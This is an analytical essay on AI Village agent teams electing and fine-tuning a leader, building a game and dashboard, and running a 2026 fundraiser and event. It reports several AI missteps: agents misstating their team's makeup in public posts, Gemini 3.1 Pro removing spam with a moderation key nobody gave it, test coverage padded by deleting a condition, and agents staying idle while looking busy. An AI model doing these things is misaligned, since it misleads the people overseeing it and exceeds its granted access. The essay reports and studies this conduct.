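The agents used approval voting, in which each voter can support any number of candidates. DeepSeek, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got nine approvals. Nine agents voted in a second election that Friday, so if turnout was similar on Monday, nearly every voter approved of all three. You would expect this from agents that agree to almost every request, and it is weak evidence of whom they preferred.

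In the runoff, DeepSeek got seven votes, one of the other two candidates got one, and the third got none. AI Digest doesn't explain why the voters favored DeepSeek. Sonnet had a much longer record of useful work. Gemini had some experience of giving orders, but it hadn't gone well. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that during the poverty project Gemini sent messages such as "Your goal is countermanded" and blamed other models' logic instead of examining its own work. If its teammates remembered this, they had a reason to vote for someone else. DeepSeek had joined only late in 2025, so they also had less to hold against it. These explanations are guesses about a single vote, which nobody can repeat the way researchers repeat simulated elections among language models.

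The next day, the agents still saw a banner with the instruction to elect a leader. GPT-5.1 said DeepSeek's term lasted a week, not a day, and the team went back to work. GPT-5.1 had no authority to decide this, but its reading was sound because the organizers had asked for a leader who would choose "this week's goal". The agents voted again that Friday anyway, after finishing their first project. DeepSeek won 9-0, with a vote from its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

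### What DeepSeek decided and who did the work

DeepSeek first decided that the team would make an interactive fiction game, a story in which the reader chooses what happens next. Over the next three days, the team mostly fixed problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet collected the game's files in an archive but made it private, so nobody else could open it. Once the others had access, they found syntax errors, duplicate scenes, missing content and broken links.

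The agents needed four rounds of repairs. The first restored a missing scene but created new dead ends, and the second removed the dead ends but broke the story's endings. The third fixed the endings but left old backups and other development files in the archive. The fourth version had none of these problems. The usual repository was write-protected, so the agents published the game through a public Google Drive link. DeepSeek then declared it "DEPLOYED AND SIGNED-OFF", about half an hour before the deadline.

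Claude Opus 4.5 saw each repair through checking and wrote from scratch six scene definitions that were missing from the backups. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 wrote the programs that checked the game. Gemini 3 Pro probably didn't need DeepSeek to give it this job. AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro* describes it as a self-appointed senior engineer that had been running integrity checks since it arrived in November.

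Individual checks were unreliable. Several agents reported no broken links, and then the next agent found serious faults. But the next agent did check, whereas the June 2025 team spent four days searching for o3's mailing list because o3 said it existed. The January 2026 agents also found the dead ends in their game before publishing it, while the earlier team left its audience to find those in its branching story. The 2026 agents were more capable models, and they could run a program over the game's files, which is much harder with a slide deck.

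DeepSeek chose the project and approved the result, while Opus 4.5 did the most to produce it. It is less clear whether Opus 4.5 also coordinated the work, because AI Digest doesn't quote either model assigning tasks to anyone. The summary, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, calls Opus 4.5 "the debugging hero", and praise of one Claude model by another deserves some caution. But anyone with the files could check the claim about the six scenes, and the summary also includes unflattering details about Sonnet 4.5, which took a whole day to package an archive, with nine sessions ending early.

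Gemini 2.5 Pro posted "I am waiting" about every 45 seconds. It recognized that this was cluttering the chat and tried to stop by using the pause function. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes the same loop throughout the model's stay, with hundreds of nearly identical messages. The team's elected leader, DeepSeek, did not have this habit.

### The archive on DeepSeek's machine

DeepSeek was limited to text and a command line. It could still choose a goal and approve a finished game, but the limitation mattered on Friday, when it chose to build a knowledge base about the Village.

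The agents quickly merged 40 entries covering roughly the previous two weeks, but DeepSeek couldn't get the finished archive off its machine. It tried to serve the file over the web, but the other agents' machines couldn't connect. Uploading it to Google Drive required an interface that DeepSeek couldn't see. DeepSeek then converted the file to text and began posting it in the chat in 12 pieces, but the first piece exceeded the length limit and was cut short. Several agents had prepared to reassemble the pieces, but the archive was still on DeepSeek's machine when the day ended.

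Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost a picture the same way in June 2025, when it pasted the image into the chat as text. It was still in the Village, but AI Digest doesn't report that it or anyone else remembered the earlier failure. An image sent in smaller pieces might have got through.

DeepSeek depended on its teammates in both projects. In the game project, other agents had the files and could publish them, so DeepSeek's lack of a browser hardly mattered. It became a problem in the other project, where DeepSeek had the only finished copy. A text-only agent can lead well if it leaves the last step to someone with a browser, but neither DeepSeek nor its teammates seem to have planned for this.

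### Designing a leader in May

On 26 May, the organizers asked the #best room, then made up of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, to train its own leader. The agents did this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behavior. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

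The organizers' message in AI Digest's *Finetune your leader!* (2026) encouraged the agents to take their time and discuss what they wanted. The agents could try out each version as a live agent in the Village, and would start following it only after voting unanimously to keep it.

Opus 4.7 read the instructions for the training service and asked the others what skills and personality the leader should have and what data to use. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the organizers' own analysis, credits GPT-5.5 with defining the role. GPT-5.5 wanted a manager that would assign work to the team and have no vision of its own.

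This suited how GPT-5.5 worked. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* describes it as an auditor that verifies other agents' work. During its stay, it directed other agents about as often as they directed it, and it carried out 92 percent of the requests it received. An agent like this benefits from a leader that assigns clear tasks, perhaps more than from one with grand ideas.

Opus 4.7 proposed training a very small model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, although the service didn't offer the Llama model. While the other agents were still getting oriented, Opus 4.7 wrote ten scenarios and the ideal leader's response to each. One was about being kind to an agent that hadn't replied for four hours, and another was about not forcing a consensus.

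Opus 4.7 then did roughly what this scenario warned against. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a somewhat larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because it would perform better. Opus 4.7 ignored this suggestion and took GPT-5.5's silence as agreement. It told Kimi that they nearly had a consensus if Kimi was happy with the plan, and Kimi enthusiastically agreed.

Kimi's answer was deference in the strict sense. Kimi could have noticed Gemini's suggestion in the chat and asked about it. Opus 4.7 had become the emergent leader of a team that was meant to be designing a formal leader. It did so partly by speaking first to teammates who rarely objected, as o3 had, but it had also done a good deal of the work by then, which o3 had not.

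Gemini was right that the model was too small, but its suggestion might have failed too, since the model that eventually worked was Kimi K2.6 itself.

### Training on 35 examples

The agents combined Opus 4.7's ten scenarios with 25 examples from the Village's history, which gave them 35 rows of training data. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had searched the records of 11 to 15 May, which Kimi had picked out as a period of good leadership. The agents never used more than 89 rows. According to AI Village, training even a simple behavior usually takes hundreds or thousands.

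The first version produced empty replies. The second leaked markers from its private reasoning. The third looked good enough to try in the Village. The other agents welcomed it, but it sent no messages for eight minutes. It was trying to work out what to click and never found the tool for sending chat messages. Opus 4.7 realized that they had trained it on conversations about coordinating work, whereas a real Village agent has to handle long prompts full of tool descriptions and event logs.

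The next day, the agents made ten more versions. They all voted, reluctantly, to submit the tenth version overall, which had the best test results, even though they knew stray text sometimes got into its answers. GPT-5.5 insisted on telling the organizers about this defect.

The fine-tuned leader had worse problems than stray text. AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader* reports that the model gave one coherent reply and then began typing tool calls into the chat as if they were messages. It got stuck and sent the organizers the same complaint eight times in three minutes. The agents considered going back to version 8, but found that its training data had the same fault.

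At this point a human, Binksmith, made the most important technical decision about the new leader by telling the agents to stop training small models and use Kimi K2.6, which could already operate in the Village. Binksmith writes that the organizers sometimes step in when the agents diverge massively from a goal.

The agents now prompted Kimi to act as the leader they wanted and recorded 22 unique answers. Training a copy of Kimi on these answers would teach it to respond that way without the prompt. The names of the last versions, v4-curated56 and v7-aug-64, suggest that the agents trained on 56 and then 64 examples, presumably by repeating or varying the 22.

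The new leader's one remaining defect was that it kept giving placeholders instead of facts, which the team blamed on the training data. Claude Opus 4.8 joined the room on 28 May and found the real cause the same day. Nobody had told the model its goal during the tests, so it made something up. Opus 4.8 added one line stating the goal, and the score of v4-curated56 rose from 0.793 to 0.927. It may have helped that Opus 4.8, as a newcomer, had no notes in its memory attributing the defect to the training data.

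The agents then voted unanimously to keep the leader. AI Digest's two accounts link this vote to different versions of the leader, so there may have been two votes. The leader first got lost on the Village's website, which showed it a live picture of its own screen. It told the team that "[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader" was stuck in a loop, apparently without realizing that this was its own name, even after Gemini had told it twice. Once it got out, it proposed a set of software tools for coordinating agents and gave each teammate a part to build, and they finished the same day.

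Much of this ability may not have come from fine-tuning. Ordinary Kimi could already give the 22 answers when prompted, and AI Village asks whether including them in the leader's prompt would have worked just as well. Fine-tuning made the leader cheaper to run and perhaps more consistent, but it can't have added much to what Kimi could already do as a leader.

### Why the agents asked for so little

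The organizers hoped for a leader that combined the best qualities of its makers. Instead, the agents focused on making training fast and cheap, although nobody had asked them to. AI Village suggests the agents may have drifted towards simpler preferences during their many hours in the Village.

To explore this, the organizers asked separate instances of the models what makes a good leader. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended "Empowerment over Micromanagement", GPT-5.5 also argued against micromanagement, and Opus 4.8 listed self-awareness. These instances had none of the Village agents' memories, so the contrast with the Village agents is consistent with memory having changed what those agents wanted.

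But the separate instances also had an easier task. People asked about good leadership in general tend to mention admirable qualities, while someone who has to train a leader soon thinks about which model will run. A fairer test would have given fresh instances the same training service and goal. GPT-5.5's definition also doesn't really conflict with its later answer, since a manager can assign work without controlling how people do it.

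The agents' arrival dates are weak evidence for drift. Gemini, the agent that asked for a more capable model, joined on 20 May, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. That was less than a week before the goal began, while the other three agents had been there for about a month or more. This is only one suggestion from one agent, so the timing could easily be a coincidence.

AI Village also suggests that the models tend to do the least that a person might have meant by a task. This would explain the cheap model and the short list of examples without involving memory. It doesn't fit the agents of 2025, which planned an experiment with 90 conditions and more than 200 human subjects, but those were mostly different models.

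### The week of Village Pulse

On 1 June, the organizers gave the leader its own accounts and put it in charge of #best. The other agents in the room were Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. Opus 4.7, which wrote the first ten scenarios, had moved to #rest, so it never worked under the permanent leader.

The leader chose to build Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the Village, such as how many messages agents send, how fast they respond and who talks to whom. According to AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026), the leader announced the project and assigned modules at 17:04, then reported a working version at 17:21. Kimi set up the commands for running it, Opus 4.8 wrote the analysis and GPT-5.5 wrote the code that produced the web page.

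In October 2025, three agents took most of a week to get a first version of the poverty screener online. Clear assignments probably helped the new team go faster, as did better models and a shared code repository. There is no way to separate these effects, because the organizers didn't also give the project to the same four agents without a leader. Controlled research on trained leaders can make that kind of comparison.

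By Friday, the team had merged between 50 and 60 changes and had 392 automated tests, which together ran every line and branch of the program. Gemini had gained the last fraction of a percent of coverage by deleting a condition that could never occur. A program with full test coverage can still produce wrong results. AI Village says the dashboard worked and looked roughly right, except that it included Binksmith among the models and showed him as highly competitive.

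The leader called Village Pulse complete on Thursday morning, then ordered more testing and features, and ran seven rounds of checks on Friday. Some of this was useful. According to AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader*, Thursday's checks uncovered a bug that put days of the week in the wrong order. (The profile, written by a Claude model, credits the leader with catching the bug, but it quotes a message in which the leader congratulates Kimi on finding it.) Still, a small dashboard probably did not need two more days of attention from five agents, and the leader doesn't seem to have considered that the team might be done.

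### Orders never to pause

The leader told its team "NO pausing, NO searching, NO standing by" in nearly every round of assignments. AI Village attributes this tone to how the agents had trained the leader. The tone was less calm than the agents had wanted, since they had aimed for a leader that was "concise, calm, evidence-seeking".

The content of the order came from the organizers, whose message of 1 June told the leader to keep itself and its team taking actions and warned them not to "switch to monitoring or waiting". The leader repeated this more emphatically. It may have learned that style from its training examples, but the organizers' message would have given it a reason to push the team even without them.

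Not all the agents obeyed. Opus 4.8 kept pausing, although an automated system nudged it to continue. Gemini 3.5 Flash's problem was that, after finishing a task, it spent several turns searching the chat history for new instructions instead of looking for something useful to do. It received nudges on nearly every day of the project.

Neither agent seems to have challenged the leader openly. Opus 4.8 may have paused because it had finished its work, which would have been reasonable on Friday. Gemini's searching looks more like a drawback of having a leader, since an agent that expects orders has less reason to find its own work. But there was no leaderless week for comparison, so Gemini may have had this habit anyway.

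The team did follow the leader's specific requests. AI Digest counts 111 requests from the leader to other agents, who agreed to all of them and carried out 99 percent. o3's teammates had followed through on only 71 percent of its requests. The leader made 3.7 more requests per hour than it received, about four times o3's highest figure in 2025.

Formal authority doesn't fully explain this obedience. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* shows that agents also carried out 96 percent of 419 requests from Opus 4.8 over its months in the Village, though it had no formal authority over them for most of that time. The newer agents seem much better than those of 2025 at doing what any teammate asks. Elected, trained and unofficial leaders may therefore differ mainly in how often they make requests.

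Influence went mostly from the leader to its teammates. The leader followed through on four of the 12 requests it received from them. These numbers are small, and some requests may have come while the leader was unavailable.

On Friday the leader ran out of credits and was offline for about an hour. The other agents merged eight changes in that time, compared with an average of about three per hour over the whole week. They may have been finishing tasks the leader had assigned, and the changes may have been small, so this doesn't show that they worked better without it. But they could clearly work without it for a while, and they had also kept going two days earlier, when the organizers took it offline to fix a bug.

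### One model in two roles

The leader and Kimi K2.6 were versions of the same model, yet the leader had the highest score on the room's delegation chart, at +3.7 per hour, and Kimi had the lowest, at −1.1. AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* calls Kimi the leader's "most diligent follower".

This is unusually good evidence that a model's place in a team depends on more than its family. Kimi models would look exceptionally dominant if the organizers had published only the leader's figures, and submissive if they had published only ordinary Kimi's. The two agents differed in their fine-tuning, memories and instructions from the organizers, any of which could account for much of the gap. Ordinary Kimi had produced the leader's training examples when its teammates asked it to, so instructions alone may have been enough to change much of its behavior.

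Among the agents without such an office, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at +0.8. In AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*, which compares more agents over a longer period, it still ranked directly behind the leader, at +0.4. Nobody had trained or elected Opus 4.7 to lead, but it had organized the creation of an agent that did lead.

### Why nobody tried to replace the leader

Any agent in the room could call a vote to replace the leader, but none did. AI Village suggests that the agents' tendency towards consensus kept them from removing the leader. They had shown this tendency a few days earlier, when they unanimously approved version 10 despite their reservations, and before that, when Kimi accepted Opus 4.7's claim of near-agreement.

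But the agents may also have been content. They got the manager they had asked for, one that handed out clear tasks. Their dashboard worked, and they praised the leader until the end. Gemini's praise is weak evidence, because AI Digest's profile describes the model as relentlessly grateful, and the others may also have been polite. This leader mostly wasted some of the agents' time, so one that gave plainly harmful orders would have been a better test of whether they would stand up to it.

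The organizers also suggest that the leader drove the team forward too fast for anyone to reflect on its leadership. This explanation is less convincing, because the agents had opportunities to ask whether they wanted a different leader. Opus 4.8 paused repeatedly, Gemini spent many turns looking for orders, and on Friday all four had an hour without the leader. Each agent also had to stop regularly to decide what to write in its memory. But everything around them, from the organizers' message to the automated nudges, encouraged them to think about the next task.

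The rule for removing the leader also discouraged a vote. All four followers had to agree, so a single satisfied agent could keep the leader in place. A successful vote would send them back to fine-tuning, which had produced two failed leaders before Binksmith stepped in. An agent with mild complaints had little reason to call a vote, especially when the goal was due to end on Friday.

Yet the main obstacle was probably the lack of any objection, rather than the need for unanimity. This team had readily reached unanimous decisions, and a majority rule would have made no difference unless an agent objected and asked for a vote. Even Opus 4.8, which kept ignoring the order not to pause, apparently never objected.

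The organizers eventually retired the leader themselves, in the kickoff message that AI Digest published for 8 June. In the same message, they gave the four remaining agents in #best an event to organize, without naming anyone to lead them.

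## The fundraiser and the event repeated, April to June 2026

In spring 2026, the organizers gave the Village's first two goals to stronger models. The second fundraiser raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total, and the second event drew 15 people, down from 23. Both numbers fell even though the agents had become much better at building websites, sharing code and checking each other's work. Most of the likely reasons have little to do with how the agents worked together, though the fundraising team also chose its audience badly.

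### The anniversary team

The fundraiser started on 2 April, exactly a year after the first one. According to the opening message in AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), the organizers limited it to #best because the 2025 team had only four agents. They moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 into the room for the fundraiser, where it joined Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents in #rest played a role-playing game. Claude Opus 4.7 arrived on 17 April and Kimi K2.6 on 22 April, two days before the fundraiser ended.

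Binksmith recommended a charity that people would recognize, and the agents unanimously picked Doctors Without Borders (MSF). A familiar name probably helps when asking strangers for money, but it helped less on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers want evidence that a charity does more good per dollar than others. The 2025 team had such evidence from GiveWell. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the forum that MSF was among the most effective global health organizations, citing only an unspecified "EA-aligned analysis". Readers downvoted the progress reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) posted there.

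Both agents also misdescribed their own team in public. Sonnet wrongly listed DeepSeek among the collaborators. Gemini, which posts on the programmers' site DEV Community as gemini-3-1-pro, wrote in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* that it was one of 12 agents running the campaign, but there were only four.

### Who did what

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the fullest account of how the agents divided the work, *We are 5 AI Agents who built a 29-page Charity Website*. According to it, the team had no lead agent and coordinated through chat and commits (saved changes to shared code). GPT-5.4 looked after the data and the Twitter account. The two Opus models built the interactive parts of the site and fixed its bugs, and Sonnet 4.6 posted on outside forums. Gemini did the work that needed a browser because, it said, its screen still worked while its teammates' screens kept freezing.

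If that is right, Gemini's role came from a technical accident and reversed the situation of a year earlier, when Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with its computer more than any other agent.

AI Digest's human-written comparison of the two fundraisers broadly matches this participant's description of its own team, which is not the best evidence by itself. According to the comparison, Opus also set up the donation page and made a promotional video. A Claude model had opened the donation page in 2025 too.

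The agents kept the donation total in one file that all of them could read and that their website drew on. This solved the problem that had produced so many trackers in 2025, but errors still occurred. A faulty text replacement once removed a digit, so the site showed $60 raised instead of $360. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 soon repaired all 29 pages, though they may have duplicated each other's work.

The team also produced a lot of other material, including two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies, guides to getting an employer to match a donation, and a poem that would unlock at $500. In another post, *New YouTube Video*, gemini-3-1-pro offered free code reviews and custom scripts in exchange for donations.

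Opus produced the most by far. It joined ClawPrint, a blogging platform for AI agents that had 37 writers, and left 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Opus overproduced outside this goal too. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a model that often produces more than it has an audience for, including an archive of more than 44,000 imaginary chambers built for another project.

Sonnet 4.6 wrote over 34 ClawPrint articles and produced the campaign's strangest marketing. On an agents' message board modelled on 4chan, a forum known for crude arguments, it addressed readers who might "ever want to put a human life ahead of the pronoun debate". It seems to have written a lot outside the campaign too. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that it produced 24 essays about the Village on its first afternoon, over a month before the fundraiser.

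GPT-5.4 got barely ten followers on Twitter. AI Digest compares this with the hundreds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet attracted in 2025 and concludes that Sonnet models excel at social media while GPT models don't. The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.4, because visitors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chat could follow its account and tell others about it. Sonnet 4.6 didn't run a Twitter account for the campaign, so the two families never did the same job under the same conditions.

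GPT-5.4 also repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor its teammates. AI Digest likens this to refreshing your mailbox so that nobody gives you new tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much the same under the fine-tuned leader, so the habit isn't limited to GPT models. Agents may use the search tool this way simply because it lets them look busy while they wait.

GPT-5.4's attention to detail was more useful at the end, when it changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of pages. The summary on AI Digest's page describes this as work that benefits everybody. But AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* lists copy edits to pages nobody had visited among the agent's typical downsides, and notes that its real successes came when a particular person wanted a specific thing.

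### Advertising to other AIs

The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. They had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and they promoted the fundraiser in the same places. They published files that let other agents read the donation total automatically. They also made appeals for donations. In *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, for example, gemini-3-1-pro asked fellow agents to keep "telling your humans to donate".

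Appealing to other agents made some sense, since an agent without money may work for a person who has some. According to *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), the idea came partly from a human supporter called Minuteandone, who suggested the line "Tell your human to donate to MSF." For the plan to work, another agent had to read the appeal and pass it on unprompted to its human, who then had to donate, but no account shows this happening.

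The nearest case is a donor with the GitHub username AliKelDev, who gave near the end of the campaign. This person had earlier posted a tweet to confirm Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. So the team's activity on Moltbook had some connection to a donation, but through a human who already knew one of the agents.

Gemini noticed that much of the effort was wasted. It saw that the agents on these platforms were going round in circles talking to themselves, and it listed the threads it should stay out of in its memory. This was a sensible rule. Then Gemini shortened its memory, and the reason for the rule became far more dramatic: it now had to avoid the threads to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". (Its public account of the team likewise calls the Village a simulation, although the donations were real.)

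The rule still worked even though its explanation was no longer right. Gemini seems to have kept the observation to itself, which hurt the team more than the faulty explanation did. AI Digest found it in the agent's memory, not in the chat, and Opus's comment count suggests that the warning didn't reach Opus, which needed it most. Similarly, in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best pictures had stayed on its own machine.

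Kimi arrived too late to change the plan. AI Digest reports that Kimi published five ClawPrint articles about verification and trust before lunch on its first day. The comparison of the two fundraisers calls Kimi a "bandwagon hero" that may have picked up every bad habit in the group, from spamming agents' message boards to waiting for something to happen.

It is hard to know how much of this Kimi copied from its teammates, who had been writing about verification for weeks and whose posts and messages were most of the information it had. But Kimi kept writing protocols and checking records for months after the fundraiser, while working on quite different goals. Its teammates may only have given it an early occasion to do what it was already inclined to do.

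### Proving that the campaign was genuine

Because the agents worried that people wouldn't trust a fundraiser run by AI, they set it up so that donors didn't need to trust them. Kozobarich quotes their motto, "Verify the rails, not the custodians." Donations went straight to the charity through the donation site Every.org or MSF's own page, and anyone could check the total.

The principle is good because a donor who follows an official link doesn't need to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 is honest. But once that link was on the website, more proof could add little, and the agents kept producing it. Kozobarich found that they put more effort into building and promoting their checks than into reaching people who might give. The agents treated doubt about the campaign as the main obstacle, although most potential donors had presumably never heard of it.

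Opus 4.7 took the theme furthest, with 33 posts about verification and about whether an agent remains the same agent over time. Several were retractions, and one was titled "Third Retraction In Four Days". According to AI Digest, Opus 4.7 publicly corrected a comment it thought it had made up, then found the comment on the second page of the site's listing and had to correct the correction. Such honesty is admirable, but these posts about Opus 4.7 itself gave the team's small audience no new reason to donate.

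Meanwhile, Minuteandone, a person outside the team, found a problem with the campaign's honesty. Minuteandone said the website's tool for generating thank-you letters felt like lying, because the letters weren't personal and the agents hadn't written them. The agents fixed the problem. Their checks had concentrated on where the money went rather than on what the campaign told its donors.

Outreach was also harder for these agents than producing proof, because they could build another page of receipts without anyone's approval. They had a rule against contacting strangers without permission and hesitated to open accounts. GPT-5.4 assumed it couldn't create a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it that it could.

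### Why the team raised less

For part of the campaign, the agents aimed too low because they believed the 2025 team had raised $232, a figure they had seen on what they called "Sonnet's page". On 10 April, which they took to be the last day, they celebrated reaching $235 and asked for just $15 more to meet a new goal of $250. Binksmith gave them the true figure, $1,984, on 14 April.

The four agents had shared the mistake, much as the 2025 team had shared o3's mailing list. This time the agents accepted the correction immediately and began aiming for more than $2,000.

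By then the agents had raised $300. On 15 April, Tekofsky pushed them to do more than post links, and they built most of the site, the videos and the games over the next few days. Donations stayed at $360 from 15 donors until two more people gave a total of $150.

The 2026 fundraiser's shorter length explains little of the gap. The 2025 fundraiser lasted 38 days by AI Digest's count and the 2026 one lasted 23, but the 2025 team had already raised most of its money after three weeks.

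Smaller gifts mattered more, accounting for roughly half the shortfall. The two pages from 2025 had 26 supporters, who gave an average of about $76. In 2026, 17 donors gave an average of $30. At the 2025 average, the new team would have raised about $1,300 from them. The size of the gifts probably depended more on who happened to be watching than on anything the agents did.

AI Digest's explanation also centers on the viewers. People following the Village gave most of the money in 2025, when they could chat with the agents. In 2026 they could only watch. The second fundraiser was also less novel, because the 2025 one had been the world's first run by AI and agents had since become an ordinary part of many people's jobs.

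The organizers had also tightened the rules. The 2025 agents could send a press release to a newspaper if they could operate the email program. On 14 April 2026, the organizers introduced a tool for requesting permission to contact strangers, and a bug lost every request the agents made that day. Tekofsky fixed the bug the next day, but approvals remained slow.

None of this shows that the 2026 team worked together well. That has to be judged by what the agents did, and their record is mixed. They shared files reliably, repaired each other's mistakes and seldom waited for one another. They also spent weeks on an audience that couldn't donate, and Gemini, which saw part of the problem, apparently didn't raise it. The team shifted towards human donors after people criticized it.

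The summary that calls the campaign "genuinely impressive" also warrants some caution, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it and another instance of that model was on the team.

### Two proposals for one event

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 began planning the San Francisco event on 8 June, without the fine-tuned leader. This time Schiavo, who had hosted the 2025 event at a day's notice, would work for them for a week with a budget of $1,000.

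The team didn't need a leader to get started. GPT-5.5 immediately proposed a "Human × AI Field Day", Opus suggested an "AI Village Showcase & Meetup", and the agents merged the two ideas before Schiavo had said hello. The event was called the Showcase, though "Field Day" was written on the cake. The agents gave demonstrations, and guests could make things with them at stations.

Merging proposals makes agreement easy because nobody has to give anything up. Merging had gone badly with the Global Data Mosaic, but this time the two ideas were similar, and a booking for Saturday 13 June limited how far the plan could grow.

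### Who gave out the work

GPT-5.5 handled the paperwork, and AI Digest calls it the event's "logistics spine". On the first day it made about 20 commits covering the schedule, food, printed materials, volunteers and a ranking of journalists to approach. It also kept a to-do list assigning tasks to Schiavo, a human who had agreed to carry them out.

Opus took over when the agents had to act together. On Thursday, while Schiavo was shopping for supplies, it decided to rehearse one of the live demonstrations without her. The four agents had to speak in a fixed order, and they finished in under two and a half minutes without talking over each other. Opus called the start and the end. On the night of the event, it also wrote the instructions Schiavo used to run it.

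For much of the other work, agents claimed jobs instead of being assigned them. On the day of the event, Gemini took on clearing test entries from the Artifact Wall, a projected page for guests' contributions. Opus volunteered to handle bugs there, and GPT-5.5 prepared a backup script that it promised not to run unless asked. In 2025, agents had often duplicated jobs that others had already announced. Announcing jobs worked better here because each claim covered one specific task.

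AI Digest's delegation figures also suggest that Opus directed the others lightly and that no agent dominated as o3 had, though they are averages over months, not just the six days of this goal. Over its whole time in the Village, Opus made 0.2 more requests per hour than it received. Gemini received 0.4 more per hour than it made, and Kimi about 0.5 more.

### Testing the plans as a shy guest

Claude Fable 5 joined the Village on Tuesday 9 June, and the organizers moved it to #best that afternoon. It first went through all the event materials as "Sam", a shy guest with no technical background who wouldn't ask for help.

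Sam got stuck. One station was meant to work without a host but had nothing for a guest if the live demonstration failed. A sign listed outdated times, and a web page had been broken since someone pasted code into it incorrectly on 4 June. Fable 5 reported each problem with a severity rating, and the team fixed them all by the end of the day.

The method worked because it made agents consider a specific reader rather than quality in general. An agent pretending to be Sam has to work out what a sign tells someone who is too embarrassed to ask, instead of only checking that the sign exists.

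Being new probably helped too. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* suggests that the newest agent was the least attached to the plans. On its first day, Opus 4.8 had also found the real cause of the fine-tuned leader's defect. But these are only two cases, and both newcomers were recent Claude models, so they may have succeeded because of their ability rather than because they were new. Teams could test this by asking an existing member to clear its memory before it checks the plans.

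Fable 5 also built the Artifact Wall and a web application called Prompt Relay. It caught two serious printing errors just before the deadline. One was probably that QR codes had disappeared from a poster when a program converted it to PDF.

Fable 5 was unavailable for the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under an export control directive from the US government. The organizers told the team that day. The event could still go ahead because Fable 5 had left working software that others knew how to operate.

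### The same sheet twice

On Saturday, Schiavo asked for a one-page guide for Aimee and Noah, two friends who would help with the demonstrations. Opus wrote one within minutes. Gemini immediately announced the same guide, and according to AI Digest, both agents had done the job. Such duplication happened several times that day.

Schiavo had asked the whole room, and each agent was quick to help. The page took only two minutes to write, so the agents had little time to tell each other they had started. The duplication did almost no harm in this case, and addressing the request to one agent would have prevented it. More capable agents may duplicate small tasks even more often, because they finish before they can coordinate.

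### Missed cues

The live show went less smoothly than the rehearsal. At 7:30 pm, Schiavo gave Opus the cue for the welcome, but Opus was consolidating its memory and took 69 seconds to answer. GPT-5.5 prompted it. The agents had also forgotten the command that turned text into speech, and had to repeat their lines after a human helper named George reminded them. Schiavo called Kimi twice before it delivered the fourth line.

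Kimi missed its next turn altogether. The agents were taking turns telling the audience whom they were excited to see. GPT-5.5 had started before Opus could introduce the exercise, but the agents still spoke in order until Kimi's turn. Schiavo called Kimi several times, then suggested improvising. Opus told the room that Kimi's answer would remain "a happy mystery" and finished the segment itself.

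Kimi later said it had been consolidating its memory with out-of-date information during the demonstration. It resolved never to consolidate memory during a live slot and to check the chat every 15 seconds. Opus had missed its own first cue for the same reason, so the scaffold is at least partly responsible. Memory consolidation does no harm during a normal working week, but it can make an agent unavailable when someone is waiting for it at a live event.

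But Kimi was also unreliable in a later exercise described by AI Digest, in which the same four agents took turns playing a human while the others acted as assistants. Kimi went silent for hours on its assigned task and then delivered its numbers with a broken link. It had performed its part correctly in Thursday's rehearsal, so it could follow the sequence. The record doesn't show whether its later silence also came from memory consolidation.

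The automated system made matters worse by nudging GPT-5.5 and Opus for pausing too often, even though they were supposed to wait for a cue.

Opus noticed two spam entries on the Artifact Wall while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was responsible for clearing the wall, was paused. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in #rest, outside the event team's room, but had been reading the team's messages through the history search. It found the moderation key in a file and removed the entries before the doors opened. The same kind of searching had looked like busywork in April, but here it let the agent handle a problem nobody had asked it to watch for. However, nobody had given it the key for this purpose, and a more cautious team might not welcome its use.

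In the evening's best-known moment, a guest called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera. Gemini took it for a utility knife, GPT-5.5 for cloth or a strap, and Opus for a blank white rectangle. The agents hadn't simply copied whichever teammate answered first, as the 2025 team tended to do with o3's claims, but none of them seems to have treated the disagreement as a reason for doubt.

Toshi also complained that the event felt generic. Opus replied that the agents had made everything safe because they couldn't see the room and were afraid of failing in front of people. The team did favor paper and backup plans, but Opus's account of its own fear is weak evidence of why it planned that way, since it was answering a guest who had just asked for a less generic answer.

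### What Schiavo's role changed

Unlike the visitors of 2025, Schiavo had a defined role, which the organizers set out in their opening message. She had experience running events, could spend the money when the agents asked, and was available from nine to five. She could object to the agents' plans or suggest others, but she was there to serve their aims rather than her own.

As a result, the team booked a venue on the first day, whereas the 2025 team had searched for 26 days and ended up in a park. Schiavo offered the agents a choice between The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and Vivarium, which holds about 300. They unanimously chose The Fold, she signed the rental agreement, and by mid-afternoon the team had paid for the room and put up a sign-up page.

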